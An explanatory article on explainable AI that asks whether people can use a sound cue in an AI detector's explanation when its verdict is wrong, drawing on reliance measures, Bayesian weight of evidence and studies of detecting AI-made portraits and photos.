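# Can people use the evidence in an AI's explanation when its verdict is wrong?

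## What a partly correct explanation is and how its use is tested

AI systems that classify things such as medical scans, news claims or photographs often give a reason with their answer. Designers add the reason so that people can check the answer before acting on it. The field that builds and tests these reasons is called explainable AI. Most of its experiments test whether reasons help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A narrower question is whether people can identify and use the right part of a reason when the answer is wrong.

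In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 198 face portraits to 19 vision-language models, which are AI systems that take in both images and text. Some portraits were real photographs and the others were AI-made versions of the same people. For each portrait, a model returned "real" or "AI", a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason. One of the three best models in the June 2026 batch judged an AI-made portrait to be real with a confidence of 95. Its reason described the face as natural, which gives a reader no evidence to use.

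Here is an invented output for a similar fake: "Real. The skin on the cheeks is unusually smooth, but the light falls naturally and the forehead shows pores." The wording is plausible, since over-smoothness and skin texture each appeared in nearly half of the 3,738 reasons Kim and colleagues collected. The *verdict* is the final answer, "real". The *explanation* is everything that comes with it as a reason. A *cue* is one feature that the explanation names or shows. This one has three: the smooth cheeks, the light and the pores. A *partly correct explanation* has at least one cue that is present in the case and points to the true answer, while other parts are wrong or point the other way. This explanation is partly correct because the smooth cheeks point to a fake, even though the verdict is wrong.

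Someone who reads only the verdict goes wrong when the detector does, but someone who reads the remark, looks at the cheeks and reconsiders may not. There is some evidence that these two ways of using the output are distinct in practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separately measured following the AI's advice, using its explanation, and using the underlying evidence. People who said they relied on the system more also followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and used its explanations somewhat more (0.26). Those who used the evidence tended to report less reliance on the system, a difference that a single reliance score would not have shown.

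### Four things "correct" can mean

Is the remark about the cheeks correct? It depends on what the word covers, and researchers use it for at least four properties.

The simplest test of an explanation is whether the features it cites are present. If it cites unusually smooth cheeks in a portrait, anyone can look and check. An explanation can fail even this test, for example by mentioning pores on a forehead that has none.

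A cue that is present helps the reader only if it is also diagnostic. A *diagnostic cue* is more common when one answer is true than when the other is. Suppose over-smooth cheeks appear in 60 of every 100 AI-made portraits and in 20 of every 100 real ones. The cue then favours "fake" by three to one, and that ratio determines its weight of evidence when it is considered alone. The cue can still mislead, because a heavily retouched wedding photograph has smooth cheeks too. There is at least a hint that texture is informative in practice. Kim and colleagues reanalysed survey data from human judges and found that, of nine visual cues on a checklist, texture was the only one whose users were more accurate (by 3.8 percentage points) after allowing for age, sex and device. This evidence is indirect, because the survey recorded what people said they looked at and not how often the cue appears in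 each kind of image.

Cues also differ in how well they fit the verdict. "The light falls naturally" supports the verdict "real", while "the skin is unusually smooth" fits it poorly. In a *verdict-consistent explanation*, the cues support the verdict, whether or not it is right. When the verdict is wrong, a perfectly consistent explanation is a problem because every cue in it supports the error.

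The remaining property is faithfulness. A *faithful explanation* reports what produced the verdict. Our detector might have answered "real" because of camera noise in the background and then generated a sentence about skin, even though the skin played no part in the answer. A reader can't tell this from the sentence alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which satisfy people, from faithful ones. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) draws on this distinction and argues that only systematic intervention can test for faithfulness. For the portrait, a researcher could roughen the cheeks in an image editor, run the detector again and see whether the verdict or the confidence changes.

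The three cues in the invented explanation score quite differently:

| Cue | Present in the portrait? | Diagnostic? | Fits the verdict "real"? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually smooth cheeks | Yes | Yes, of "fake" | No | Unknown without an intervention |
| Natural light | Yes | Hardly, since good fakes have it too | Yes | Unknown without an intervention |
| Pores on the forehead | No | Yes, of "real", if they were there | Yes | Unknown without an intervention |

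For a person who wants to know whether the portrait is fake, presence and diagnostic value matter most. The remark about the cheeks helps even though it conflicts with the verdict, and it would help just as much if the detector had never used the cheeks. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer repairing the detector, or to a user wondering what else it will get wrong. If the detector did rely on the light, an explanation that cites the light is faithful but gives the reader almost no evidence about whether the portrait is fake.

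These distinctions matter because studies use "correct" in different senses. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024), a bird identification study, counted a written explanation as correct when it matched the description of the species that the AI had *predicted*, which is fit with the verdict. In one case it reports, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler and supported its answer with the three most similar pictures on file, all of them Tennessee Warblers. This is an *example-based explanation*, which shows similar past cases instead of naming features. It was incorrect under the study's definition, even though it was the most useful information on the screen for a birder trying to name the bird.

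*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) uses "partially correct" in a different sense, for explanations that partly fit the predicted class, whether or not that class is the true one.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" to mean faithfulness. The researchers showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted stretch that overlapped by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent with the stretch that had determined a simulated classifier's answer. Participants tried to predict that answer, and did worse at 70 and 55 percent than at 100. This is a useful result about understanding a machine, but a person who can predict that the detector will answer "real" doesn't yet know whether the portrait is real. So a finding that "incorrect explanations" hurt or help people means little without knowing which of the four properties the researchers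 varied.

### Answering twice

Suppose a person sees the fake portrait together with the wrong verdict and the remark about the cheeks, and answers "fake". The remark may have helped, or the person might have answered "fake" anyway. To find out, researchers use a *two-stage design*, in which people answer alone, then see the AI's output and answer again. The idea comes from older research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. It is now close to standard, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a two-step or multi-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

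In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), for example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked participants to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants read each plain review, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the verdict was wrong on half of them.

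With a first answer, a verdict and a final answer, each of which can be right or wrong, every case follows one of eight paths. Schemmer and colleagues build two measures from them:

- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person stays right.
- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.

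Here is how they work on 100 invented portraits, judged as real or fake.

| First answer | AI's verdict | Cases | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |

RSR is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent. RAIR is 10 out of 25, or 40 percent. The person began with 65 right answers and ended with 70, which happens to equal the AI's score.

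The table also gives two counts of *over-reliance*, which means following the AI's verdict when it is wrong. This happened in 14 cases. In 6 the person abandoned a right answer, and in 8 the AI confirmed a wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues count only the 6, because in the other 8 the person might have been unable to do the task. Both counts are defensible. The first measures how often people followed a wrong verdict (14 of 30, or 47%), and the second measures how often people who started with a right answer abandoned it for a wrong verdict (6 of 20, or 30%).

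RSR and RAIR need to be read together because a person can score 100 percent on either one without reading the explanation. Someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100 percent and a RAIR of zero, and someone who always copies the AI has the reverse. In the hotel experiment, the highlighted words raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a difference right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. RSR went from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which is indistinguishable from no change. The highlights seem to have helped people accept right verdicts, but there is no sign that they helped anyone resist wrong ones. With standard errors of about 3 points on each figure, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in RSR.

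An overall score can be even more misleading. Suppose the AI is right on 70 cases out of 100, and explanations make people accept an extra 5 percent of its verdicts, right and wrong alike. They gain 3.5 right answers and lose 1.5, so the total improves by 2 although nobody has become better at spotting errors. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is again no detectable difference. The paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction formally by splitting a person's losses, measured against an ideally rational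 decision-maker, into a part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and a part due to failing to tell which cases to follow it on.

### The path that both measures leave out

The bottom row of the table is the one that matters for partly correct explanations. It covers the 10 cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's verdict were both wrong. In 2 of them, the person still ended up right. A case in which the person reaches the right answer this way after reading the explanation is a *recovery*. Because the verdict was wrong, the explanation was the only thing the AI showed that could have supplied the right answer. Recovery is therefore the most direct sign that someone used evidence from a wrong verdict's explanation.

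Neither RSR nor RAIR counts recoveries, because RSR starts from cases where the person was first right and RAIR from cases where the AI was right. If a much better explanation turned all 10 cases where both were first wrong into recoveries and changed nothing else, final accuracy would rise from 70 to 78 percent, but RSR and RAIR would stay at 70 and 40 percent.

Schemmer and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where the person and the AI both start wrong and the person ends right. They see these cases as human-AI collaboration more than reliance, though they grant that such cases matter for team performance. The exclusion is reasonable for a measure of reliance, but it means that experiments reporting only RSR and RAIR can't show the effect in question, however large it is. Raees and Papangelis list these cases as "appropriate reliance" in the older scheme that looks only at the final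 answer, and as "beneficial under-reliance" in a scheme that tracks how far technology dominates its users. Neither category separates people who used a cue from people who didn't.

Schemmer and colleagues also treat the bottom row as a case of the AI confirming the person. This is correct when there are only two possible answers, such as "real" and "fake", because a person and an AI who are both wrong must have given the same answer. With more options, they can both be wrong and still disagree. For example, a birder might say Nashville Warbler and the AI might say Orange-crowned Warbler when the bird is a Tennessee Warbler.

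The number of options also matters because, when the only choices are real and fake, rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer. Somebody who distrusts every machine will call our portrait fake when the detector calls it real, without looking at the cheeks. The image collection behind the bird study has 200 species, so rejecting "Orange-crowned Warbler" leaves 199 names, and a blind guess among them is right about once in 200 tries. Birders guess better than that because they can see that the bird is some kind of warbler, but distrust alone doesn't tell them which one. When a person switches from a wrong name to "Tennessee Warbler" after seeing three pictures of Tennessee Warblers, the pictures are the obvious reason.

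### Crediting the cue

Even a recovery doesn't prove that the person used the cue. People sometimes change their minds on a second look without any AI, and when there are only two options, changing a wrong answer always gives the right one. An odd remark can also make the whole output seem unreliable, so the reader rejects the verdict without learning anything about the portrait. To show that the cue itself caused the recovery, an experiment needs several groups of people judging the same portraits under different conditions. The percentages below are invented and give the share of fake portraits that people finally call fake.

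| Condition | What people see before the final answer | Finally right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The portrait a second time | 60% |
| Verdict only | "Real" | 45% |
| Cue only | "The cheeks are unusually smooth" | 72% |
| Wrong verdict, diagnostic cue | "Real", with the remark about the cheeks | 57% |
| Wrong verdict, irrelevant cue | "Real", with a remark that the collar is slightly crooked | 53% |

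Adding the diagnostic cue to the wrong verdict raises accuracy from 45 to 57 percent, but the crooked-collar condition shows that 8 of those 12 points come from attaching any misgiving to the verdict. Only 4 come from the remark about the cheeks. A researcher who ran only the verdict-only and diagnostic-cue conditions would credit the cheeks with all 12. The cue-only condition shows that people can use the remark when no verdict stands beside it, since they score 12 points above the no-AI group. In this example, then, the wrong verdict destroys about two thirds of the cue's value. A partly correct explanation can undo most of the harm of a wrong verdict and still leave people worse off than with no AI, as here, where 57 percent is below the no-AI group's 60.

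The irrelevant cue should be about as long as the diagnostic one, as visible in the portrait, and as suspicious in tone, but no more common in fakes than in real photographs. "The light falls naturally" would be a poor choice because it agrees with the verdict. Explanations using it would differ from those using the smooth cheeks both in whether the cue carries information and in whether the explanation contradicts itself.

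The experiment also has to include real portraits and correct verdicts. Otherwise, participants will soon learn that the detector is always wrong and that they should answer the opposite. Some of the real portraits should come with the same kind of remark about skin. A person who calls every portrait with such a remark fake will do well on the fakes but badly on retouched photographs. Someone who checks the cheeks and weighs them against the rest of the face should make fewer mistakes on the retouched photographs.

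Few experiments include anything close to the full set of conditions. The usual control is the verdict alone, as in the hotel study. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, likewise compared a verdict-only group with groups who also saw feature-based explanations, example-based ones or both, with 274 participants in all. None of the styles improved any form of reliance over the verdict alone, and the styles containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong verdicts. This kind of comparison can show that an explanation changed what people did, but a test like the crooked collar is needed to show whether they used what it said about the case.

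## How much a cue should count once the verdict is known

An experiment can show that a remark about smooth cheeks changed people's answers, but judging whether it changed them by the right amount requires a standard. Probability theory supplies one. If a detector labels a portrait "real" but its explanation mentions suspicious skin, the standard is the probability that the portrait is fake, given both the verdict and the remark.

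### Weight of evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75 percent chance of a fake means odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The over-smooth cheeks that favoured "fake" by three to one have a likelihood ratio of 3.

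The *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of that ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so weights for and against a hypothesis add up like weights on a pair of scales. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good recalls that Alan Turing used such weights in codebreaking in 1941. Turing's unit, the deciban, is 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. One deciban of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good considers it roughly the smallest weight people can notice.

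Weights add up this simply only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other among fakes, and also among real photographs. A verdict and a cue from the same detector rarely are. For such cases Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give a conditional form, which for a cue and a verdict becomes:

> weight of the cue = log [ P(cue | fake, verdict) / P(cue | real photograph, verdict) ]

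The vertical bar means "given". The ratio therefore compares only images that received the same verdict.

### The same remark, worth a lot or a little

In this invented example, the detector judges 2,000 portraits, half of them fake. It calls 90 percent of the real photographs and 20 percent of the fakes "real". When it calls a fake "real", its explanation mentions suspicious texture 30 percent of the time. The last two rows differ only in how often the explanation mentions suspicious texture when the detector correctly calls a photograph "real".

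| What the reader knows | Fakes | Real photographs | Chance of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Verdict "real" | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| Verdict "real", texture remark (on 5% of real photographs) | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Verdict "real", texture remark (on 20% of real photographs) | 60 | 180 | 25% |

The detector's verdict of "real" lowers the odds of a fake from even to 2 to 9. If the detector makes the remark on 30 percent of fakes and 5 percent of real photographs, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the odds to 4 to 3. In decibans, the verdict counts for −6.5 and the remark for +7.8. The reader should now answer "fake", even though the detector said "real" and is right 85 percent of the time.

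If the figure is 20 percent instead of 5, the ratio is only 1.5. The reader should then be a little more suspicious of the photograph than before, but still answer "real". The remark would justify answering "fake" after this verdict only if it were more than 4.5 times as common among the fakes as among the real photographs.

The weight of a remark about skin texture depends on how often the detector makes it about fakes it has called "real", compared with real photographs it has called "real". How suspicious the remark sounds matters little, and even the general link between smooth skin and fakes is only a rough guide, because the fakes the detector misses may well have more realistic skin than the average fake. A language model may also routinely add a caveat about texture, to real photographs as often as to fakes, and then the remark is not evidence of a fake even when it is true. These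 frequencies have to be measured from a model's actual explanations.

The absence of the remark is also evidence. In the 5 percent version, a "real" verdict without the remark lowers the chance of a fake from 18 to 14 percent.

The gain in overall accuracy is small. In the 5 percent version, a reader who switches to "fake" at every texture remark gains 60 correct answers and loses 45, raising accuracy from 85 to just under 86 percent. In the 20 percent version, the same policy lowers accuracy to 79 percent. An experiment could therefore contain a cue that justifies switching every time it appears and still show almost no change in overall accuracy.

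### Counting the same evidence twice

When the verdict is "real", a reader may count a cue that agrees with it, such as "the light falls naturally", as a second reason to answer "real". But if the detector returned "real" because of the light, the verdict and the cue are only one reason.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that natural light appears in 80 percent of real photographs and 40 percent of fakes. On its own, this cue halves the odds of a fake, so a reader who adds it to the verdict lowers the chance of a fake from 18 percent to 10. But suppose the detector mentions natural light in 95 percent of its correct "real" verdicts and 90 percent of its wrong ones. Then the mention should lower the chance only to about 17 percent. A reader who goes down to 10 has counted the same evidence twice and underestimates the chance that the verdict is wrong.

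Cues can also overlap. "The skin is unusually smooth" and "there are no visible pores" are nearly the same observation. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses an interface that displays weights of evidence. It adds up the weights of separate features, assuming the features are independent. The general formula from Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoids this assumption by weighing each feature in light of those already counted.

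The most important overlap is between the AI's evidence and the person's own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people ignore this overlap, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. In one of its examples, a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of sick patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5 percent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. But if both flags came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second would add nothing, and a doctor who treated them as independent would put the chance at 83.1 percent when it was still 6.5 percent.

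Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. They express the effect of AI help as the value of what is new to the person minus a penalty for using it badly. With enough overlap, the penalty is larger than the value, so an informative AI makes decisions worse. This can't happen to an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore what is redundant.

There is good evidence that experts make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them, judged by agreement with a panel of five specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they did not become more accurate. They improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability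 and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. In the model that best fitted their answers, they gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own and treated it as independent of what they had seen in the same image. The AI gave no written reasons, so the study measures double counting of predictions, not of cues.

Double counting evidence can prevent a recovery. Suppose someone who correctly classifies 70 percent of real portraits and 70 percent of fakes judges a fake to be "real". The detector also returns "real", but remarks on a texture that has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of "fake". If the two judgments are independent, their agreement leaves a 9 percent chance that the portrait is fake, and the remark raises it to 36 percent, so staying with "real" is reasonable. If the same flattering light fooled them both and the person's judgment adds nothing to the verdict,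 the remark raises the chance from 18 to 57 percent, and the person should switch. Someone who treats the judgments as independent in this second case will stop at 36 percent and wrongly stay with "real".

### Looking at the cheeks

So far the reader has had only the detector's text, and its remark about texture could be false. A person who has the portrait on the screen can check that remark against the image.

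In the version where the remark was nearly useless, the detector made it about 60 fakes and 180 real photographs, so the chance of a fake was 25 percent before anyone checked the skin. Suppose the detector often makes the remark without cause, and the skin is really over-smooth in 54 of those fakes and 45 of those real photographs. If a person looks and finds over-smooth skin, the chance of a fake rises to 55 percent (54 of 99). If the skin is ordinary, the chance falls to 4 percent (6 of 141). The remark was poor evidence by itself, but it was a fairly good guide to what the person should check.

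Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make this difference precise in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They prove that an explanation computed from the image and the verdict adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such a reasoner has extracted everything the image shows about the answer, including whatever the cheeks show. So anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people miss things. An explanation can then help by providing information itself or by directing people to information already in front of them.

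The proof doesn't apply when the AI has information the person lacks, such as the data a camera stores with a file. A remark about that data would give even an ideal viewer of the portrait new information, but it would also be harder to check.

### Must an explanation verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, take a stricter view. They argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way through, but a bad path doesn't prove that there is none.

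Most explanations don't offer anything like a path. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive. The review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can confirm that every highlighted phrase is in the text and still not know whether the label is right. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong". Conversely, a bad reason can lead people to reject a correct answer.

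Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation enabled verification, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others this did not happen, and in the remaining three it also happened without explanations. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known, and the tasks, which include mazes and loan applications, differ in many ways besides verifiability.

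An explanation can contain one sound cue even when its verdict is wrong. Smooth cheeks, for example, don't verify anything, because retouched photographs have them too. But the worked example shows that an unverified remark about them can raise the chance of a fake from 18 to 57 percent, so the theory is too strong if it is read strictly, as implying that the remark is useless. Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, and expect that a drawing of 90 percent of the maze path would still help. If partial verification counts, though, their claim comes close to saying that explanations help when they make good evidence easy to get, which few people would dispute.

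Guo and colleagues reject the requirement outright. They point out that information that verifies nothing about the case, such as a general notice that the detector is unreliable, can still improve a decision by changing how people use what they know. This seems right in principle. For a partly correct explanation, the useful questions are whether the person can check the *cue* and how much it should count if it is there.

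Fok and Weld's account also leaves out a way an explanation can help after the verdict proves wrong. They assume that the person must then solve the problem alone. In one of their calculations, a person who is right 80 percent of the time works with an AI that is right 10 percent of the time and whose explanations always show whether it is right. Together they are right 82 percent of the time. The whole gain comes from the AI's correct answers, and when the AI is wrong, the person is still right 80 percent of the time.

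A partly correct explanation can do better than that. Another of their examples asks where Albert Einstein was born and includes an encyclopedia passage saying he was born in Ulm and his family later moved to Munich. If an AI answered "Munich" and highlighted that passage, a reader could reject the answer and find the right one in the same sentence. The Tennessee Warbler pictures could likewise help a birder identify the right species. With many possible answers, then, people are most likely to recover from a wrong verdict if the evidence against it also identifies the right answer.

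### Why people may depart from the calculation

Few people multiply likelihood ratios when they judge a portrait. One well-known shortcut is *anchoring*, in which people start from a number or answer they have been given and adjust it too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies this idea to AI advice, drawing on a theory that people stop adjusting when they reach something plausible because further adjustment takes time and effort. In the worked example, a reader who starts from the verdict and gives the texture remark half its proper weight arrives at 35 percent and keeps the answer "real".

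Anchoring therefore predicts that moderately strong cues will lead to few recoveries, and to more when people see the cue before the verdict. But people can also anchor on their own initial answer. When a recovery is needed in a two-option task, that answer and the AI's verdict are the same wrong option.

Measured anchoring is weaker than the theory might suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts in pathology, the average weight on the AI's advice was 0.51, where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. The experts' own first estimates had slightly more influence than the AI's, and time pressure narrowed the gap. Moving halfway is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good, so it isn't in itself a bias. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight. Anchoring on the verdict may be a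 bigger problem for people without a firm view of their own.

People may also not look at the evidence, because checking takes effort and skipping it can be reasonable. In the example with 240 texture remarks, a person who answers "real" every time is right in 180 cases. Checking the skin every time raises that to 189, or one more right answer for about every 27 checks. That may be worth it if missing a fake does serious harm, but someone paid by the portrait will probably skip the check. This account predicts more recoveries when a cue points to a definite spot that people can inspect in a second, and fewer under time pressure. It also predicts that those who do look will mostly draw the right conclusion. Effort doesn't explain cases where people zoom in on the cheeks, see the smooth skin and still answer "real".

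Finally, people may assume that an AI that gives reasons knows what it is doing. Fok and Weld cite studies in which simply having an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Le and colleagues conclude from earlier work that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is right. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights hold no evidence about a review, so much of the benefit probably had another source. People may have followed the AI more readily or just read more closely.

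If people take reasons mainly as a sign that the AI is competent, adding any explanation to a wrong verdict should make them recover from it less often, even when the explanation contains a sound cue against the verdict. Citing a crooked collar instead of the smooth cheeks should then make no difference.

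## What AI explanations contain when the verdict is wrong

The explanation that called a fake portrait "real" but mentioned its unusually smooth cheeks is a made-up example. If actual detectors rarely produce explanations like it, readers will find little useful evidence when the verdict is wrong, however well they weigh it. Several research groups have looked for such evidence in detectors' explanations, without asking people to use it.

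The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to answering the question. In it, 19 models each judged 66 real photographs and 132 AI-made portraits, half of them from ChatGPT-4o and half from Google's Imagen 3. A language model then sorted the models' 3,738 one-sentence reasons into 15 types of cue, such as hair, eyes and lighting, and a sentence could count under several types. The coding model was not told which portraits were fake or which verdicts were right. It was also one of the 19 models tested, which is a weakness, but a simple keyword search gave similar results for each model.

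About 45 percent of the AI-generated reasons described the face as uncanny or too perfect, and 43 percent called the image natural or realistic. Almost none expressed doubt or mentioned a hunch, whereas 49 percent of the people who judged the same portraits in an earlier study reported relying on a feeling. So readers can't tell from the wording of a model's reason which verdicts were close calls.

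### Why one cue can look both excellent and terrible

When a model cited over-smoothness on an AI-made portrait, it was right 24.4 percentage points more often than models were on AI-made portraits in general. When it cited over-smoothness on a real photograph, it was right 77.6 points less often than models were on real photographs in general. When it called the image natural, it was right 73.0 points less often on AI-made portraits and 17.1 points more often on real photographs.

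A cue that carried no information would produce nearly the same numbers as over-smoothness, which may seem to be an excellent cue for fakes and a terrible one for photographs. For example, a detector that gets 75 percent of fakes and 80 percent of real photographs right could add "the skin is over-smooth" to every "AI" verdict and to no "real" verdict, without examining the skin.

| | AI-made portraits | Real photographs |
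|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector, all verdicts | 75% right | 80% right |
| Imaginary detector, verdicts citing over-smoothness | 100% right | 0% right |
| Difference for the imaginary detector | +25 points | −80 points |
| Difference that Kim and colleagues measured | +24.4 points | −77.6 points |

Every explanation that mentions smoothness comes with the verdict "AI", which is right for fakes and wrong for real photographs. This difference in accuracy follows entirely from the cue agreeing with the verdict.

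Even so, the remark could still be informative. A detector that examined every cheek carefully, but mentioned smoothness only when it answered "AI", would produce the same flip. Splitting the results by what the image really is can't distinguish that detector from one whose remark is worthless. The useful comparison is between images that received the same verdict, as in the section on weighing cues.

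### Holding the verdict fixed

Kim and colleagues made this comparison too. Among "AI" verdicts, those that mentioned over-smoothness were right 12.2 points more often than those that didn't. The difference was 9.8 points for verdicts that called the face uncanny or too perfect. Among "real" verdicts, those that mentioned skin texture were right 25.9 points more often. This is a large difference, since the published figures imply that only about six in ten "real" verdicts were right.

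Among "real" verdicts, calling the image natural added 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The estimate is imprecise because only 62 "real" verdicts did not call the image natural.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the main cues indicate which verdict the model gave and are not demonstrable evidence. That fits "natural" well but skin texture less well, and they acknowledge a gradient, with concrete surface cues keeping some value once the verdict is known. However, skin texture is of little help to a reader looking for a remark that suggests the verdict is wrong. When a model answers "real" and mentions skin texture, it is presumably describing pores or fine lines that support its answer. The warning sign is then a "real" verdict whose explanation doesn't mention skin. A reader could use that only after seeing enough of the detector's explanations to know what it normally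 mentions.

A reader of any one detector might also not see a gain of 25.9 points, because the comparison pools all 19 models, and their "real" verdicts differ widely in accuracy. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-made portrait, so all its "real" verdicts were right. Llama 4 Maverick called nearly everything real, and by its published error rates only about 38 percent of its "real" verdicts were right. If the better models mention skin texture more often, those mentions will go with higher accuracy even if they don't help in judging the particular face. The same problem affects the 12.2 points for over-smoothness. Repeating the comparison within each model would show whether the gains remain.

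### How often does "real" come with a warning?

The published percentages imply roughly 1,600 "real" verdicts. All but 62 of them, or about 96 percent, called the image natural, so the description was close to a fixed phrase. Those explanations could still have contained a suspicious cue, because "natural overall, though the skin is rather smooth" would count as calling the image natural. But the models had to answer in one short sentence, which left little room for such a qualification.

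When a model mentioned over-smooth skin on an AI-made portrait, it called the portrait real at most roughly 3 percent of the time. This limit can be worked out from the published differences in accuracy. Explanations that described an AI-made portrait as natural were 73.0 points less accurate than average, and accuracy can't fall below zero, so average accuracy on these portraits was at least 73 percent. Explanations citing over-smoothness were 24.4 points above that average, so they were right at least 97 percent of the time.

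That makes at most about 50 explanations, while the models took roughly 600 or more fakes for real photographs. So at most about one missed fake in twelve came with a remark about over-smooth skin, and the true figure could be much lower. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a detector mentions suspicious texture on 30 percent of the fakes it misses, which is far too high for over-smoothness in one-sentence explanations. Other suspicious cues might add to the total, and anyone can count them, because Kim and colleagues released the cue codes for every explanation along with the verdicts.

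Running the detector again might help a reader more than studying the first explanation more closely. When Kim and colleagues changed the four labelled examples that each model saw before the test, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once over six runs, partly through random variation. If the wording follows the verdict, a model could describe the same cheeks as natural in one run and over-smooth in the next. This is a guess, since the researchers coded the explanations from only one run.

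### Stock phrases

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested a broader range of images than portraits. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, showing dented cars, spoiled food, torn clothing and receipts. They then had each of six image generators make a counterpart of every photograph, which produced 1,200 fakes. Four vision-language models judged whether each of the 1,400 images was real or fake and gave a reason of one or two sentences. In addition, 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images each.

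The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the fakes, and the best model caught only 58 percent. Every wrong verdict was therefore "real", so the explanations are useful for checking whether suspicious cues appear alongside such errors.

The explanations mostly contained nothing specific. Tan and colleagues found stock phrases, such as a statement that no AI artifacts were visible or that the textures looked natural, in 96 percent of the reasons that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave for answering "real". The figure was 79 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, 45 percent for each of two Gemini models from Google, and 14 percent for people. In a typical case, GPT-5.1 accepted a fake photograph of food because the lighting, depth of field and crumbs resembled those in an ordinary photograph, a description that fits almost any indoor picture.

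The Gemini models more often gave checkable details. For example, one reason for a "real" verdict on a damaged car listed torn plastic, an exposed radiator and dust on the windshield. But these cues all support the verdict, and a good generator can produce a dusty windshield. The coding scheme had a label for reasons that included cues both for and against the verdict. That label would have identified many partly correct explanations, but the results don't include how often it was used.

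Sometimes the models' explanations lacked evidence from everyday experience rather than surface detail. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate next to freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models labeled it real with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7, and GPT-5.1's explanation cited the texture of the food and the plate as evidence. Participants appealed to everyday experience in roughly one in five of their reasons, while the models almost never did.

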